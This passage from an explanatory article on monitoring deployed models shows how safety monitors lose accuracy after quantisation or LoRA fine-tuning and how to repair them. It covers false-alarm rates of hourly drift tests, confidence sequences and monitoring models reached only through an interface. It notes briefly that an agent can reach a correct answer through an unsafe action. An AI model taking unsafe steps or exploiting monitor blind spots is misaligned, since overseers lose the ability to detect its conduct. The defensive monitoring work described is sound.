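| Quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely) | 0.002–0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantised model) | 0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The frequency of big drops also depended on the task. Monitors for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for monitors that told unsafe requests from safe ones that only look unsafe.

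The updated model's internal values usually still contained the information the monitors needed. Duan retrained the monitors on these values and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC over 42 cases. A second repair needed no labels and left the monitor frozen. It ran the same prompts through the old and new models, learned a map from the new internal values back to the old ones, and applied the monitor to the mapped values. In a separate set of tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but it requires a working copy of the old model and a set of prompts.

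The percentages don't apply to D3M, which computes one statistic for a whole batch and whose last layer also makes the base model's predictions. If fine-tuning the feature extractor damages that layer, ordinary accuracy tests should detect it, but they wouldn't detect an outdated alarm threshold. Based on the benchmark, it is still reasonable for operators to prioritise recalibration after any fine-tuning, and to at least check the false positive rate after quantisation, which a hospital might use to fit a model onto a small device.

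### Thirty-six false alarms a month

An hourly test runs 720 times in 30 days. At the 5% level, it raises about 36 false alarms on unshifted data. If the batches are independent, there is a 71% chance of at least one on the first day. A hospital that tests 30 models this way can expect more than 1,000 false alarms a month.

Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the month at 5% would require a stricter threshold, with a level of about 0.007% for each test. Estimating such a threshold directly takes at least 14,400 reference values, while D3M normally has 1,000 and Detectron 100. With 100 values, the strictest threshold Detectron can set still gives about seven false alarms a month. With 1,000, D3M can reduce that to about 0.7. A forward-only monitor like D3M has an advantage for frequent testing because it can produce more reference values with little compute, while Detectron has to train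 up to five classifiers for each one.

An operator can also wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If batches are independent, two alarms in a row occur by chance in 0.25% of pairs, or about twice a month. This rule works poorly when consecutive batches contain many of the same patients, because one unusual group can then trigger both alarms.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time somebody computes it, so over hundreds of hours some intervals will almost certainly be wrong. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability, however long the series runs. One simple way to build it is to spend the 5% gradually, giving test number $t$ the share

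$$\alpha_t=\frac{6}{\pi^2t^2}\times 0.05.$$

The first test gets 3%, the hundredth gets 0.0003%, and the shares add up to 5% over an endless series of tests. With a standard bound on the error, the margin after 720 tests is about 2.4 times as wide as for a single test. Schirmer et al. and Zhang et al. use a more efficient construction that adjusts to how much the observed losses vary.

The drawback is a slower alarm, partly because these monitors track the average error rate since the start. Suppose a model has a 4% error rate for 1,000 hours, then jumps to 20%, and the operator tolerates an increase of five points. The average takes another 455 hours, or 19 days, to pass 9%, and allowing for the margin of error adds to the delay. If the jump came after only 100 hours, the average would pass 9% in less than two days. Restarting the test every month limits this delay, but each restart carries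 a new 5% risk of a false alarm, which means about one false alarm every 20 months. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a looser guarantee, on the average time between false alarms, for cases where a late alarm does more harm than a false one.

An operator could build a confidence sequence from D3M's disagreement rates if each batch contains new patients. This would limit false alarms over the monitor's whole life when the data hasn't shifted, but not when it has shifted harmlessly. Nguyen and colleagues don't test this.

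### Models behind an interface

Many organisations now use a language model that they can reach only through a provider's interface. The provider keeps the training data and the weights, so the customer has no source data to store or delete. The customer also can't run Detectron, which needs the training data, or D3M, which needs access to the last layer.

The customer can still monitor the model's answers. If the model sorts messages into categories, a test on the category counts requires only those answers. The customer can also keep a fixed set of labelled cases and send them to the model every month to find out whether the provider has changed it. Suppose that, of 200 cases, the model now gets 16 wrong that it used to get right, and four right that it used to get wrong. If the model were no worse, a result this lopsided would occur only about 0.6% of the time. Because the cases stay the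 same, this test can't detect a change in the customer's own inputs.

The customer needs labels from current use to do this. The method by Zhang and colleagues suits this situation because it needs no access to the monitored model beyond its answers. They applied it to a language model and used another language model as a judge to supply the artificial labels.

In a November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from vendors and other sources outside academic research. Systems that look up documents before answering need separate checks on the search and the answer to show which one failed. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the review recommends recording the steps as well as the result, since an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. It also calls for evaluations in live production and more work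 on validating proxies, the measurements that stand in for real quality.
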